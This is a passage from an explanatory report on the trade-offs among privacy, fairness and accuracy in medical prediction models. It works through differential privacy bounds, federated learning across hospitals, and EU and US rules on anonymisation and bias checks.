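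The true-positive rates in this dataset are 100% and 0%, which violates even a loose version of equal opportunity. Agarwal's theorem therefore also covers approximate fairness, along with other common criteria such as equalized odds and statistical parity.

### Why the theorem rules out less than it seems to

Agarwal's version still applies if a hospital only tolerates a small fairness gap, but not if it accepts a small chance that training produces an unfair model. The proof counts a model as possible however improbable it is. If all 10,000 records change and epsilon is 1, the privacy guarantee only keeps the model's probability above e^(−10,000) times its original value. That factor has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, so the guarantee allows a probability too small to matter to a hospital.

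The theorem also requires fairness on every possible dataset, including ones where everyone in a group has the same record. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar result holds for realistic data.

The argument no longer holds when delta is above 0, because a result with a probability below delta on one dataset may then be impossible on the next. Still, the noise in DP-SGD can in principle produce almost any model, so at best the method can be fair with high probability. Cummings and colleagues proved that this weaker goal is achievable by describing an efficient method that is private, useful and, with high probability, approximately fair.

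Equal opportunity can also force a model to be trivial without any privacy requirement, as Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, show. Here is one of their examples, scaled to 800 patients:

| | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, low risk | 300 | 135 |
| Group 1, high risk | 100 | 75 |
| Group 2, low risk | 200 | 150 |
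| Group 2, high risk | 200 | 160 |

A model that flags everyone is right about 520 patients. Leaving the first row unflagged raises this to 550, but the model then catches only 36% of readmissions in group 1 and 100% in group 2. Withdrawing enough flags from group 2 to equalise these rates would lose at least 137 correct predictions, more than the 30 gained. Flagging everyone is therefore the most accurate fair choice. Accuracy and fairness conflict here because the records don't determine who is readmitted. If they did, a perfect model would satisfy equal opportunity.

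### How many patients approximate fairness needs

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues calculated how much data a private and approximately fair model requires. Their simpler method trains an ordinary model without using patients' group membership. It then counts patients by group, outcome and prediction, and adds random noise to each count. It uses the noisy counts to calculate how often to change the model's answer in each group so that error rates match across groups.

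Let N be the number of readmitted patients in whichever group has fewer of them, and β the accepted chance of failure. If the method aims for no gap at all, the gap in true-positive rates on the training data is at most

8L / (Nε − 4L), where L = ln(4 × number of groups / β).

With two groups, a 5% chance of failure and an epsilon of 1, L is about 5.1:

| Readmitted patients in the smaller group | Largest gap in true-positive rates |
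|---|---|
| 20 | No guarantee |
| 200 | 23 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 percentage points |

The guarantee requires more than 20.3 patients in every combination of group and outcome. The blood disorder group has only 20 readmitted patients, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and even for a slightly larger group it would be too weak to be useful. But these limits are for the worst case. The noise typically changes each count by about two patients, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

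This method protects only the group label. It would help hide whether a particular patient has the blood disorder, but an attacker might still recognise the rest of her record. The hospital must also know each new patient's group to adjust the prediction.

*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that Jagielski's results don't contradict the impossibility theorem because they allow a delta above 0. This explanation is incomplete because the simpler method has a delta of 0. That method avoids the contradiction because it may fail to meet its fairness limit with probability β.

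The team's other method trains the model under a fairness constraint and doesn't need the group label at prediction time. It repeatedly penalises unfairness, up to a maximum penalty B. A larger B tightens the fairness guarantee but weakens the accuracy guarantee. Without privacy, more rounds of training could reduce the error, but differential privacy requires more noise in each round as the number of rounds grows. On a dataset of about 2,000 US communities, the simpler method balanced accuracy and fairness well at meaningful privacy levels, but this one did not.

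### How far privacy can shift fairness

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, compare a private model with the same model trained without privacy. Noise changes a patient's prediction only if it moves the score far enough to cross the boundary between two answers. The distance to that boundary is the margin. With high probability, the change in fairness for group k is at most

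C × χ_k × √d / (nε),

where n is the number of training records, d the number of model parameters, and C a constant that depends on the loss function and the required certainty. The term χ_k averages, over the relevant patients, how sensitive the margin is to the parameters divided by the size of the margin. It is large when the model is unsure about many patients in the group.

At an epsilon of 1, the team calculated these limits, which hold with 99% probability:

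| Data | Training records | Largest change in equalized odds | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, described by 39 features | 182,339 | 9.8 points | 4.9 points |
| US census records | 1,498,050 | 0.26 points | 0.13 points |

The limits become informative at around 100,000 records, so the five hospitals would learn nothing from them about a model trained on 10,000. The limits also require a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point). Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets this condition, but the neural networks that analyze X-rays don't.

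The bound measures only the change from a non-private model, which may already serve a small group badly. This partly explains how the bound can depend on the total number of records despite evidence that small groups can lose more accuracy. Suppose the readmission model codes the blood disorder as 0 or 1 and uses a penalty as strong as the one in Mangold's experiments. Only 50 of 10,000 records contribute directly to the disorder's coefficient, each by at most 0.0001, so the coefficient can't exceed 0.005. Raising a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 40% would take a coefficient of 0.98. Privacy would do little further harm because the disorder already has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

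*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) argues that privacy's effect on fairness depends on the data. It cites a 2022 result that enforcing both fairness and strict privacy makes a model less accurate when the data contain many rare kinds of case. Feldman's argument about memorisation concerns the same kind of data.

### Randomising the group label

Local differential privacy randomises patients' data before anyone collects them, so patients need not trust the hospital with the true values. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) applies this to the group label alone and derives the best way to randomise it. With two groups, members of the larger group report a label at random, while members of the smaller group report their true label with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at an epsilon of 1.

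"Best" here means the smallest difference in outcome rates between the labelled groups, which is a questionable goal in medicine. In the readmission data, about 5,016 patients would have the label "blood disorder", but only 41 of them would have the condition. The difference in readmission rates between the two labels would shrink from 20 percentage points to 0.13. The data would look almost perfectly fair, but the label would no longer help the model identify patients at higher risk.

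Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove that less difference in the data leads to a smaller statistical parity gap in certain optimal models. The proof assumes that each group's share of the data stays the same. Their method generally changes those shares, here from 0.5% to 50%, so the theorem doesn't establish that the method works.

Their experiments are better evidence, though none used medical data. At an epsilon of 1 and equal accuracy, the average gap in error rates on census income data was 5.8 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for a leading fairness method without privacy. On criminal-justice data, the gap was 20.2 points compared with 22.3, so neither method came close to eliminating it on either dataset.

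According to the paper, nobody has found an impossibility result specific to local privacy. But Agarwal's theorem still applies if patients randomise their whole records, because a method that satisfies pure local privacy also satisfies ordinary differential privacy.

### A proposed formula for the three-way trade-off

Watson (2026) tries to combine these limits in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, proposing that for a subgroup that makes up a share s of n records, any private method must have an unfairness of at least about 1/(ε√(ns)). This is wrong as stated, because a model that flags nobody is perfectly private and has no fairness gap.

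The derivation supports a narrower claim. The formula is roughly the ratio of privacy noise to ordinary sampling error when a hospital publishes a rate for the subgroup. For a true rate of 40% and an epsilon of 1, the two errors are:

| Patients in the subgroup | Sampling error | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.28 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.03 points |

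Privacy noise matters more in small groups, as Watson argues. But for a single published rate, it is smaller than the sampling error even in a group of 50 patients. Training a whole model privately is harder because the noise affects many parameters over many steps.

Watson also proposes a minimum number of records, d/(ε²sF²), where d is the number of features, s the subgroup's share and F the largest acceptable fairness gap. This formula doesn't follow from the two conditions the paper combines, one for fairness and one for accuracy. With an epsilon of 1, a subgroup share of 0.5%, a gap of 5 points and 100 features, the fairness condition needs about 80,000 records and the accuracy condition only a few hundred. Meeting both therefore takes about 80,000 records, but the formula gives 8 million. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so a hospital can't use either to plan a study.

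The paper's case study, in which privacy widens a gap in false-positive rates from 3 to 10 points, uses illustrative numbers. The paper also reproduces measured results from Pannekoek and Spigler's work on census income data, which are milder. An ordinary neural network was 84.1% accurate, and the share of people given a positive prediction differed between groups by 13.1 points. A network trained for both fairness and privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1, was 83.0% accurate, with a difference of 4.8 points.

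Watson concludes that without more data, improving privacy, accuracy or fairness must worsen at least one of the other two, but this is true only of a model that already makes the best possible use of its data. Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray classifiers were not at that limit, since shorter training on the same images made one of them leak far less and diagnose just as well.

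## Does training across hospitals without pooling records resolve the conflict?

Hospitals often can't legally copy their records to one place. Federated learning lets them train a global model anyway. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for data on mobile phones. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

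1. A server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, but no records.
4. The server averages the parameters, and the next round starts from the average.

The usual average gives each hospital a weight equal to its share of the records. If θ_k stands for hospital k's new parameters, n_k for its number of records and n for the total, then

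θ = Σ (n_k/n) θ_k.

Suppose three hospitals train a readmission model this way. Hospital C is a small clinic with unusual patients, and local training gives it a very different value for one of the coefficients:

| Hospital | Records | Weight | Coefficient after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| B | 3,800 | 38% | 0.10 | 0.038 |
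| C | 200 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Global model | 10,000 | 100% | | 0.110 |

The global coefficient hardly reflects hospital C's patients. Pooling the records would not have helped them, because these weights already count every record equally, as pooling does. Federated averaging therefore starts with the same small-group problem as ordinary training. The server could give each hospital a third of the weight, which would raise the coefficient to 0.27. But each of hospital C's records would then count 30 times as much as one of hospital A's, which could make those records easier to recognise, as with reweighting patients.

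### When a whole hospital stands out

In federated learning, a hospital can be singled out in the same two ways as a patient, one of which is that the model performs poorly for it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* that weighting each hospital by how much data it has fits the global model to those with the most, so its accuracy can vary widely between hospitals.

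A small hospital may still gain more than a large one, because its alternative is a model trained on very few people. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated training across four hospitals with their data, using a variant of federated averaging. Compared with a model trained only on local records, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points at a Swiss hospital with 98 patients and by 3.8 points at a Cleveland hospital with 242. The standard deviation of accuracy between hospitals fell from 3.2 to 1.4 points. The samples are small, and the Swiss gain amounts to at most about eight patients.

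The updates can also reveal patient records. In logistic regression, a record with features x, outcome y and predicted probability p has the gradient (p − y)x for the coefficients and p − y for the intercept. Dividing the first by the second gives x, so a hospital that sent the gradient from a single patient would in effect send the record. Averaging over many patients makes recovery harder, but Chen's survey describes attacks that reconstructed private training images from shared gradients. The attacker could be the server or another participant.

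The server can identify hospital C as unusual without an attack, because hospital C's coefficient is 0.60 and the others' are 0.10. Only differential privacy applied to each hospital as a unit, rather than to each patient, would hide this difference.

### Fair overall or fair in each hospital?

Federated learning also raises the question of where fairness should hold. Global fairness compares subgroups across all hospitals together, and local fairness compares them within each hospital. Neither guarantees the other. The table shows how many readmitted patients two hypothetical models flag in advance:

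| | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Locally fair model:** hospital A | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Both hospitals | 26 of 100 (26%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| **Globally fair model:** hospital A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Both hospitals | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

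The first model treats women and men alike within each hospital, but it works badly in the hospital that most of the women attend. Its numbers come from a college admissions example by Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*. The second model looks fair overall because its biases in the two hospitals cancel out. Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLOCALFAIR*, argue that local fairness matters more for hospitals because each will use the model on its own patients. But local fairness doesn't protect the women in the first example, who get much worse predictions than men overall.

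Wang's team proves that local fairness does lead to global fairness when hospitals have similar patients. For equal opportunity, the overall gap in true-positive rates is at most α + β. Here α is the largest gap within any hospital, and

β = max over k of | (d/b) × (b_k/d_k) − 1 |,

where b_k and d_k are the shares of hospital k's patients who are readmitted women and readmitted men, and b and d are the same shares across all hospitals. If the ratio of women to men among readmitted patients is within 10% of the overall ratio at every hospital, a model with no local gaps has an overall gap of at most 10 percentage points. In the first example, hospital A's ratio is nine times the overall one, so β is 8 and the bound rules nothing out.

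Requiring both kinds of fairness can be expensive. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, measured the loss of accuracy on three datasets. It was 3.5 percentage points for income data, 1.4 for public health insurance data and 6.0 for 10,000 skin images with four possible diagnoses. For the skin images, they divided patients into five "communities" by age and compared women with men. The gaps below are the largest differences in the share of correct diagnoses for any condition, in percentage points:

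| Requirement | Accuracy | Average gap within communities | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 42.1 | 19.8 |
| Global fairness | 74.9% | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| Local fairness | 69.5% | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| Both | 69.4% | 11.3 | 5.6 |

Local fairness accounted for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Global fairness alone reduced accuracy only slightly and also narrowed the local gaps here, but on the insurance data it widened the average local gap from 10.3 to 16.3 points. Achieving both kinds of fairness reduced accuracy more as the communities became less alike. Cutting both gaps from 30 to 5 points lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its original value when every community had the same proportion of women, and by 8.1% when that proportion ranged from 10% to 90%.

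Duan's method explains some of this loss. After ordinary federated training, it replaces some of the model's answers with a fixed diagnosis, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the patient's sex and community. Few doctors would accept a diagnosis made that way. A method with more options than random replacement might reach the same fairness with a smaller loss.

### Correcting bias across hospitals

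Wang's team proposes FedGFT, a training method that directly targets global fairness. The server can calculate the overall gap from counts, though not from the local gaps. In the first example above, hospital A contributes 18/100 − 2/100, or 16 points in women's favour, and hospital B contributes 8/100 − 72/100, or 64 points in men's favour. Combining these gives the overall gap of 48 points in men's favour, although neither hospital has a gap of its own.

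Each hospital then minimises

L_k(θ) + λ C F_k(θ),

where L_k is its ordinary loss, F_k is its contribution to the gap and λ sets the strength of the correction. The server updates C each round, and its sign depends on which group the global model currently favours.

Wang's team compared FedGFT with plain federated averaging and with a local method in which each participant reweights its own data. These are the results for ten participants with very different data:

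| Data and groups | Accuracy, plain and FedGFT | Gap in true-positive rates, plain | With local reweighting | With FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 79.8%, 80.0% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Criminal defendants, sex | 57.4%, 56.7% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Celebrity faces, sex | 91.4%, 88.9% | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

FedGFT narrowed the gap on all three datasets, though none is medical. On the face dataset, local reweighting did about as well without losing accuracy, so a method that can fail in theory may still work in practice. When the team divided the income data almost evenly, however, local reweighting widened the gap in true-positive rates from 3.3 to 6.5 points while narrowing the gap in the share of people given a positive prediction.

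The hospitals have to share counts for each subgroup, which weakens privacy because a small hospital's counts may describe only a few people. Duan and colleagues tested adding noise to protect similar counts in the income data. At an epsilon of 0.05, the overall gap after correction was 7.2 points, compared with 1.5 without noise and 21.5 before any correction. *FedPF* (2025) likewise concludes that stricter differential privacy leaves less signal for detecting and correcting bias. The income data had tens of thousands of people split between only two participants. At the same epsilon, a count is typically off by about 20, which would make the counts useless for a hospital with 20 readmitted women.

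A clinical test comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FairFML*. They used 7,425 cases from a North American registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital to predict which patients would leave hospital with good brain function, as about 11% did. Their method adds a penalty to each site's training when men and women with the same outcome get different average scores. The sites were simulated, and in one experiment the team divided the patients into four sites with different racial mixes. Averaged over those sites, the results were:

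| Model | AUC | Equalized odds gap between the sexes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model on pooled records | 0.875 | 12.3 |
| A separate model for each site | 0.874 | 13.5 |
| Federated averaging | 0.876 | 11.9 |
| Federated averaging with FairFML | 0.867 | 6.6 |
| Personalised federated learning with FairFML | 0.870 | 4.4 |

Federated averaging alone left the gap almost unchanged, while the penalty reduced it by up to 65% with little loss of accuracy. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because each site had only about 60 test patients with a good outcome, perhaps 25 of them women. One more correct prediction for a woman could change that site's true-positive rate for women by four points. Li's team also didn't test whether attackers could recognise patients from the fairer models.

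### Hiding the updates and protecting the finished model

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any one hospital's update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5. The three contributions from the earlier example then become:

| Hospital | True contribution | What the server receives |
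|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.060 + 7 + 3 = 10.060 |
| B | 0.038 | 0.038 − 7 + 5 = −1.962 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.012 − 3 − 5 = −7.988 |
| Total | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The server gets the right total, and hospital C no longer stands out. But if hospitals A and B worked together, they could still find hospital C's contribution by subtracting their own from the total. Homomorphic encryption offers similar protection by letting the server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

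Neither technique changes the finished model. Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, provide a clear example. They used linear regression to predict changes in knee or hip pain among osteoarthritis patients in five Danish regions. Let X_k be the table of patient features in region k and Y_k the list of outcomes. Each region shared only the summaries X_kᵀX_k and X_kᵀY_k, with a secure protocol for combining them. The coefficients are

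θ = (Σ X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹ (Σ X_kᵀY_k),

which is exactly the formula for pooled records. The federated and pooled models both explained 34% of the variation in pain. An attacker who obtains the coefficients therefore learns just as much about the patients in either case.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that secure aggregation doesn't by itself limit what a released model reveals. Hospitals may need several protections at once:

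| Method | Records stay in the hospital | Server can't read a hospital's update | Limits what the finished model reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Yes | No | No |
| Secure aggregation or encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differential privacy, noise added by the server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Differential privacy, noise added by each hospital | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### Is encryption fairer than differential privacy?

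Wasif, Chen and colleagues reported in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) that encryption and secure computation gave much fairer outcomes than differential privacy when participants had very different data. They define fairness as similar performance across participants, such as hospitals, rather than across groups of patients. Their medical test divided 4,320 brain scans among 50 simulated hospitals, some with mostly Alzheimer's patients and others with mostly healthy people.

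Encryption could plausibly be fairer by this measure, because differential privacy adds noise to the model while encryption leaves it unchanged. The comparison is therefore between a model with protected output and one with unprotected output. Wasif's own results for membership inference reflect this. In the table, the fairness weight q makes training favour hospitals with higher losses, disparity is the variance in loss between hospitals, and a higher membership score means patients are easier to recognise.

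| Fairness weight | Differential privacy: disparity, membership score | Homomorphic encryption | Secure computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0.0009, 0.66 | 0.0020, 0.81 | 0.0834, 0.75 |
| q = 1 | 0.0545, 0.71 | 0.0456, 0.94 | 0.0524, 0.77 |
| q = 10 | 0.0080, 0.70 | 0.0060, 0.85 | 0.0104, 0.75 |

Differential privacy had the lowest membership score at every setting. The claimed fairness advantage is much less clear, because differential privacy had the smallest disparity at q = 0 and came close to the other methods at q = 10.

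Even these differences may not be real. Homomorphic encryption and secure computation should both produce nearly the same model as ordinary training, yet at q = 0 their disparities differ by a factor of about 40. Under the paper's formula, the membership score can't exceed 0.5, but all the scores above do. The paper also reports two very different disparities, 0.0456 in the table and 0.00015 elsewhere, for what appears to be the same encrypted setting. The study is weak evidence that encryption makes models fairer, and it gives no reason to use encryption in place of differential privacy. Encryption hides a hospital's updates from a server that might inspect them, while differential privacy limits how much attackers can learn about patients from the finished model.

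### Separate models for hospitals or groups

If a global model serves hospital C badly, the hospital could train its own. How much accuracy it would lose depends on the task. In the cardiac arrest study, with seven predictors and at least 1,000 training cases per site, local models were almost as accurate as federated ones. In the heart disease simulation, the local model was much worse for the hospital with 98 patients. The differences Das's team found were modest and fell between these two results. Federated random forests explained 34% of the variation in pain and local ones 30%, even though the federated models had differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. But the team tested every model on patients from all regions, which favours the federated model. A hospital would want to know how well a local model predicts for its own patients.

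The main privacy advantage of a local model is that the hospital doesn't have to share it. If the hospital keeps it private, outsiders can't attack it, and staff who can already see the records learn little from it. If the hospital does release the model, each of its 200 patients makes up 0.5% of the training data, compared with 0.01% in the global model. A separate model for patients with the blood disorder is riskier still, because membership in its training data reveals the diagnosis. Memorisation bias may also matter more in a local model, since many of the patients it serves will have old records in its training data.

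Hospitals can also choose something in between. Personalised methods start from a global model and adapt it to each hospital, and the same idea works for a subgroup. For the 50 patients with the blood disorder, the model could predict a mixture of their own readmission rate and everyone else's:

| Weight on the group's own rate | Predicted readmission rate | Change if one patient's outcome had been different |
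|---|---|---|
| 0% (global rate only) | 20% | Almost none |
| 50% | 30% | 1 percentage point |
| 100% (group rate only) | 40% | 2 percentage points |

Putting more weight on the group's own records brings the prediction closer to the group's observed rate, but it also increases each patient's influence on the prediction. Personalisation lets the hospital choose that weight, but doesn't remove the conflict.

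### How often do researchers measure both?

In *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026) reviewed 38 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Privacy was central to all 38, and 32 (84%) addressed fairness. They counted any study that discussed fairness substantially, even if it measured nothing. They also selected studies that discussed ethical questions, so the 84% figure doesn't describe healthcare research in general. Fairness was far rarer in the studies of private medical deep learning that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed.

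Mir's team doesn't report how many studies measured fairness and privacy together. Differential privacy appears in 24 of the 38 studies and fairness between patient groups in 22, so between eight and 22 must have covered both. Even those studies may not have checked whether protecting patients' privacy made predictions worse for a particular group. Only four considered combinations of traits, such as older women from a minority group, and only five included any real-world validation.

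## What does the law require, and how can fairness be checked without exposing group membership?

Researchers rarely measure fairness and privacy together, but a hospital that shares a model may have legal duties on both. Privacy law makes the fairness duty harder to meet because it restricts the data on race, health and disability that a hospital needs to check for bias.

### Singling out in European law

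The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Under Recital 26, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable should consider all the methods someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, "such as singling out". The GDPR doesn't define singling out, but in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EU's data-protection authorities described it as the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual in a dataset. They considered data anonymous if nobody could single people out, link their records or infer information about them.

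A patient can be singled out without being named. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes a regulators' example with five patient records, each containing sex, date of birth, postcode and an autoimmune diagnosis. No two records have the same combination, so each combination isolates one patient.

No technique can prevent isolation altogether, because an attacker can isolate someone by luck. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, give the example of 365 random Americans and the description "born on March 15th". The chance that exactly one of them fits is 37%, even if the attacker has seen no data. In general, if a description fits a share w of the population, the chance that it fits exactly one of n people is

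n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1).

For the 10,000 patients in the readmission data, this gives:

| Share of the population that fits the description | Chance of isolating one patient by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% |

*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* points out that a rule against all isolation would therefore forbid even a release that contained no information. Cohen and Nissim propose a narrower definition, predicate singling out. Under this definition, an attacker succeeds by using the released data or model to find a very specific description that isolates someone far more often than chance would. If an attacker used the readmission model to produce descriptions that each fit one person in a billion, and a tenth of them isolated a patient, the model must have revealed something about its training data.

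Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents this kind of singling out. Finding a description that fits one training record but almost nobody else is a form of overfitting, which differential privacy limits. They also prove that k-anonymity does not prevent it. This older technique blurs records until each looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 5 and the blurred data show five women in their eighties with the blood disorder. An attacker can add a condition that about one person in five meets, such as an original haemoglobin reading that ends in 0 or 1. The full description fits hardly anyone in the population, but the chance that it fits exactly one of the five women is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%.

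The 2014 opinion concluded nearly the opposite, that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that under differential privacy the risk "may not" remain. Cohen and Nissim's result is a good reason to revisit the opinion's view of k-anonymity, but their attack is modest. The description it produces has only about a 40% chance of fitting exactly one patient, and the attacker may not know who that patient is. Cohen and Nissim present their test as a minimum that any anonymisation method must pass, and passing it doesn't prove that data are anonymous.

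The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, is updating the 2014 opinion and adopted a draft in July 2026. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), keeps three tests similar to the opinion's but treats a unique record as a reason to investigate further. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

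### When a trained model is personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because its parameters may retain information about people. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such information, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data.

An average can't establish that. In Knolle's audit of medical models, attacks did little better than guessing overall but recognised a few patients almost without error. Similarly, under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if one person remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless its holder treats that person's record separately. A hospital can set aside one patient's row in a table, but it can't easily remove that patient's influence from a trained network.

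A high attack score doesn't settle the legal question either, because regulators also consider whether anyone is likely to have the patient's record and use it. The opinion doesn't define an "insignificant" chance numerically or require a particular epsilon. Under the opinion, developers should document tests such as membership and attribute inference, but passing them shows only that the model resisted the attacks they tried. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one.

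Under the draft guidelines, a developer shouldn't rely on attackers' lack of motivation, which is hard to assess and can change. The guidelines also don't treat a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition. Such a contract can only supplement technical protection, so a licence forbidding attacks would not by itself make a shared model anonymous.

A model can also be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. This follows from EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). An EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that the comments did not directly identify who wrote them. The court held that such data are not always personal data for everyone who receives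 them. But the agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors which organisations would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the data.

If the five hospitals gave their readmission model to a research institute with no patient records and no realistic way to get them, the model might be anonymous for the institute. That would be much harder to defend if anyone could download the model, because an insurer, a relative or a thief might already have a patient's record. Under the draft guidelines, data also become personal for a holder who is likely to pass them to someone who can identify the people in them. The ruling concerned written comments, so applying it to trained models is still an inference.

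For unclear cases, the draft guidelines describe a test that closely resembles the definitions of memorisation and differential privacy. A regulator or developer produces one version of the data or model with a person's record and one without it, then checks whether an inference about that person succeeds with both versions. If it does, the inference comes from facts about the population. A bank that learns from anonymous loan records which applicants are risky has not identified anyone in those records by doing so. The readmission model likewise would not become personal data just because it shows that patients with the blood disorder return more often. The test does not cover harms to groups that arise from such facts.

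The EU may still amend the GDPR through a proposal called the Digital Omnibus. Member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

### American rules on de-identified records

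HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers information that hospitals, insurers and their contractors hold about patients. It no longer protects a dataset once the holder has de-identified it in one of two ways. Under the Safe Harbor method, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and dates more precise than a year, and groups all ages over 89 together. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the Expert Determination method, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

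Safe Harbor would leave an 84-year-old's exact age, race, blood disorder diagnosis and blood values in the training data, and a model can memorise these details. HIPAA's de-identification rules cover datasets and include no test for trained models, so a hospital could follow Safe Harbor correctly and still release a model that reveals that this man's record was used. An expert could choose to consider that risk, but the rules don't require anyone to test the model by attacking it.

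A model trained on data that counts as de-identified in the United States could therefore still count as personal data in Europe. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, organisations should not describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

### Duties to look for bias

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the organisations that develop them, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It is already in force and is separate from the GDPR proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates.

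In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A May 2024 rule from the health department applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include prediction models. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

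| Rule | Who it applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bias duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as emergency triage | Providers | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, bias duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Providers | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | Providers and users of AI systems | Already applies |
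| Section 1557 rule of 2024, duties on decision tools | Hospitals and other federally funded health programmes | Compliance due by May 2025 |

European duties on medical devices may still change before 2028. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

The American duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it covers the readmission model, which uses age. A chest X-ray model with no field for race may not be covered, even though such models can detect race from the image and may miss more illness in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital that checked only its tools' listed inputs could overlook the problem. Neither law specifies a fairness criterion such as equalized odds or a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

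### What Europe permits for bias checks

A hospital has to know which patients are Black or disabled to find out whether a model misses more illness in those groups. The GDPR prohibits using data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law. The GDPR does not give special protection to data on sex or age, so checks on them are easier. In the United States, HIPAA generally lets a hospital use its own patients' records to assess and improve care without asking each patient.

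The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and all of these conditions must hold:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
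2. Technical measures limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect them, for example by pseudonymisation.
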